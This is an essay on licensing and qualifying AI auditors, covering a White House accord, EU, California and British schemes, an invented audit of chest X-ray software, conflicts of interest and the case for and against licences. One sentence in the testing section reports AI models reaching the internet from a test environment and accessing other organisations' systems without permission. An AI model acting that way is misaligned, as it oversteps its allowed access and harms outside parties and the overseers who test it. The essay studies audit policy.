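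The companies agreed to the first dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will use. The auditor's job is also unclear, since monitoring a model's safety is a much bigger task than assessing whether a company's controls work. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have no deadline for the audits themselves.

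Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The objection is correct, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. The companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors, which would make those auditors second parties in the terminology of Groves and colleagues, who reserve "third party" for assessors with no contract with the client.

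### Three kinds of expertise

"Qualified" can mean that an assessor understands machine learning, the field in which people use the system, or the hazard. Most of the proposals are clearest about machine learning.

| Scheme | Machine learning | Field of use | Hazard | Sanction for a bad assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British profession, as proposed by Groves and colleagues | Yes | In specialist tracks | General risk management | Not specified |
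| EU notified bodies for biometrics | Yes | No separate requirement | Through the Act's requirements | Loss of designation |
| Frontier auditing, as proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Yes | No single field | Safety and security | Loss of accreditation |
| California's verification organisations | For the agency to define | For the agency to define | For the agency to define | Suspension or removal |
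| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |

Assessors often need to know the field to spot the hazard in a hiring tool or a medical device. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." They give the example of a sociologist who knows how bias arises in housing markets and could design a better fairness test for software that allocates homes.

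A frontier model has no single field of use, so knowledge of the hazard matters more. The accord by itself covers hacking, biology and chemistry. An expert in computer security may be unable to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, and a biologist may be unable to tell whether the test questions were already in the training data. No individual licence could cover all of this. It is more realistic to require that the team include each kind of knowledge, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for some subjects.

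### Two reviews of one medical file

An invented example shows what a mixed team might add. A company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in emergency X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company states in its file that the software found 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs in a test. That is 90%, above the company's target of 85%.

A general auditor spends three days on the file and confirms that the company followed its test procedure, met its target, assessed the impact on patients and had a manager approve the release, so the product passes. A mixed team does the same checks and asks three more questions.

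| Question | Who asks it | Work required | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedures and meet its target? | Either auditor | Three days of reading and interviews | $4,500 |
| Were any patients in both the training data and the test? | Machine-learning specialist | One day comparing patient numbers | $2,000 |
| Had doctors already treated the patients in the test? | Radiologist | One day sorting the 200 X-rays | $2,500 |
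| What happens to patients the software misses? | Emergency doctor | One day watching how staff use the queue | $2,000 |

The machine-learning specialist finds no overlap. The radiologist knows that doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays, and that software can learn to recognise the tube instead of the lung. Of the 200 patients, 140 already had a tube. The software detected the collapsed lung in 137 of them (98%), but in only 43 of the 60 who had no tube (72%). The product is meant for patients like those 60, since the others were already being treated.

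The emergency doctor then learns that staff now assume an X-ray without an alert can safely wait. A patient whose condition the software misses may wait longer than before the hospital bought the software.

The mixed review costs $11,000, compared with $4,500 for the general one. At a hospital that sees 50 untreated collapsed lungs a year, the software would miss five of them by the company's figure and about 14 by the radiologist's. For the extra $6,500, the mixed review reveals about nine more missed patients a year at this hospital alone. That finding helps patients only if the company improves the software or the hospital changes how it uses the queue.

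The example favours the mixed team because the fault is one a radiologist would recognise. If a manager had forged the approval instead, the first auditor could have discovered it alone, and the specialists would have added only cost. The radiologist also needed the X-rays themselves, because the file alone was enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

Once one radiologist has found this problem, a standard for X-ray software could require every developer to report results separately for patients with and without a tube. A general auditor could then check for it at almost no extra cost. This would spread scarce expertise much further than putting a radiologist on every team, but it only works for faults that someone has already found.

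### Too few experts, and many ties to the companies

British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find staff with the right skills, according to Wiggin. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in Britain offer AI assurance goods and services, but only about 80 specialise in it. A strict licence introduced now would probably cause delays for many clients or raise prices.

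Frontier audits need far fewer people, because only a handful of companies build these models, but independent auditors are hard to find. People who understand the newest models well often learned about them while working for a developer, or hope to work for one later. Brundage and colleagues propose a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. This reduces the conflict of interest but also shrinks the pool of auditors, and the field changes so quickly that someone who has spent two years away from a developer may be out of date.

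Organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier models also have their own interests. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for such organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. The paper's wide authorship is still useful, because evaluators know which kinds of access they have lacked.

An evaluator can be financially independent and still face accusations of bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Whoever awards the licences will have to decide whether such ties matter. A government could use a licensing scheme to exclude capable critics if it is hostile to the movement, or strict auditors if it is friendly to the industry. This is a reason to give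 the decision to a body at some distance from government and industry. Brundage and colleagues intend their non-profit auditor of auditors to be such a body, although the government would still approve its standards.

### Critics without a licence

People without an assessor's license found many of the faults in earlier cases. Academics found the bias in the hospital algorithm, students and researchers discovered how few New York employers had published an audit, and Delve's customers compared the leaked reports. A licensing law that stopped such people from doing this work could easily do more harm than good.

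California's law carries some risk of this. It will ban unregistered people from "conducting" a covered audit as well as from selling one. A journalist who sends invented CVs to a hiring tool is probably not assessing the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with the law. A university team that obtains a company's records and concludes that its tool breaks the law is more likely to fall under the ban. The state could remove the doubt by stating that the ban applies only to people who sell audits or present their work as an official audit.

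In accounting, anyone may study a company's published accounts and call them misleading, but only a licensed auditor can sign the official opinion. Under the same rule for AI, anyone could test a system, but only a qualified assessor could sign its certification.

Critics also need protection from the companies they examine, which can close their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. That condition is reasonable for professionals with access to confidential data, but it would be less suitable for journalists or patient groups, who may not know the practices and seldom have the money to follow them.

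### Testing, back-checks, liability and access

Governments could also leave assessor qualifications as they are and work on getting better evidence. In the X-ray example, an independent laboratory with 200 X-rays of untreated patients would have found the problem without reading the company's file. Desai praises a new offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A customer would learn more about the product from tests like these than from the auditor's qualifications.

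Expertise is still necessary, but earlier, because somebody has to know that the test should use untreated patients. Tests also go out of date. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Testing the most capable models can itself be dangerous. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An evaluator who doesn't understand that hazard could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

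Back-checks, which exposed false reports in Gujarat, could also test whether qualifications are worth having, though none of the proposals depends on such a test. A regulator could have general auditors and mixed teams review files with known faults, then count the faults each group finds. If the general auditors did nearly as well, the extra expense of mixed teams would be hard to justify.

Liability would leave the choice of experts to the auditor. An auditor who has to compensate people harmed by a careless report has good reason to bring in a radiologist even if no law requires one. Insurers would probably ask about auditors' qualifications too, in effect creating a private form of licensing. But a court can help only people who know they have been harmed. The patients the hospital algorithm passed over had no way of knowing that a different formula would have put them on the programme.

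Deeper access is probably the most important addition to a requirement for qualified assessors, because a less qualified team that could examine the data might find more than a distinguished one that could not. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues reflect this, since they rise mainly as auditors see more evidence and rely less on company statements. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether even a company that lets outsiders evaluate its models, as Anthropic does, will get meaningful oversight as a result.

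### Arguments for and against a licence

The best argument for a licence is that most customers can't tell a $4,500 review from an $11,000 one if both end with the same statement. Companies therefore have little reason to pay for the better review, and careful auditors lose business to careless ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from within the industry, also describes how auditors who do the work properly get undercut. A minimum qualification would drive out the least competent sellers, and every client would have to pay for at least some expertise.

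Licensing may also make auditors more honest, as well as more knowledgeable. Someone who has spent years qualifying and could lose their licence over a false report should be less willing to sign one.

The threat of losing a licence deters only auditors who expect to be caught, and experience so far gives reasons to doubt that it is enough. Gujarat's pollution auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certification for it. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen's accountants were licensed, and neither their licences nor the firm's reputation prevented the failure.

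The direct evidence on qualifications is also weak. Groves and colleagues suggest that a professional industry may provide better services, and cite Short and colleagues' study of factory audits. But skills training made only a small difference in that study, and nobody has yet measured how much qualifications matter in AI audits.

Opponents of licensing argue that it is too early. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. This risk is serious because a customer may take a registration number as proof of skill when the auditor has only paid a fee and filled in a form. The register would have the same defect as the certificates it was supposed to improve. Supporters replied that businesses could not function without audited accounts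 and that the register was a good first step. However, AI auditors mostly lack the kind of agreed rules that financial auditors work from.

Licensing also costs money. California's administration estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this far more easily than a small group of academics with a good method. Existing firms and professional bodies also tend to help write the requirements, and they have an interest in requiring the qualifications they already hold or sell.

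Experts can also share the blind spots of the people they assess. The reviewers who missed the bias in the hospital algorithm would have met a licensing requirement for an actuarial qualification. Mixed teams partly address this problem, particularly if one member comes from outside the industry and has treated, taught or represented the people the system affects.

Groves and colleagues accept that no definitive evidence shows which assurance activities work, but argue that this shouldn't delay efforts to use them. That argument is fair for training, codes of ethics and voluntary certificates, which a profession can revise as it learns. It is less convincing for a legal ban on unqualified assessors, because a wrong rule would be hard to reverse once qualified assessors depended on it for their living. A government that wants to act sooner could require a mixed team only where a mistake could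 kill or seriously injure people. It could also publish the team members' names and qualifications with each report and have a second team repeat a random sample of the audits.
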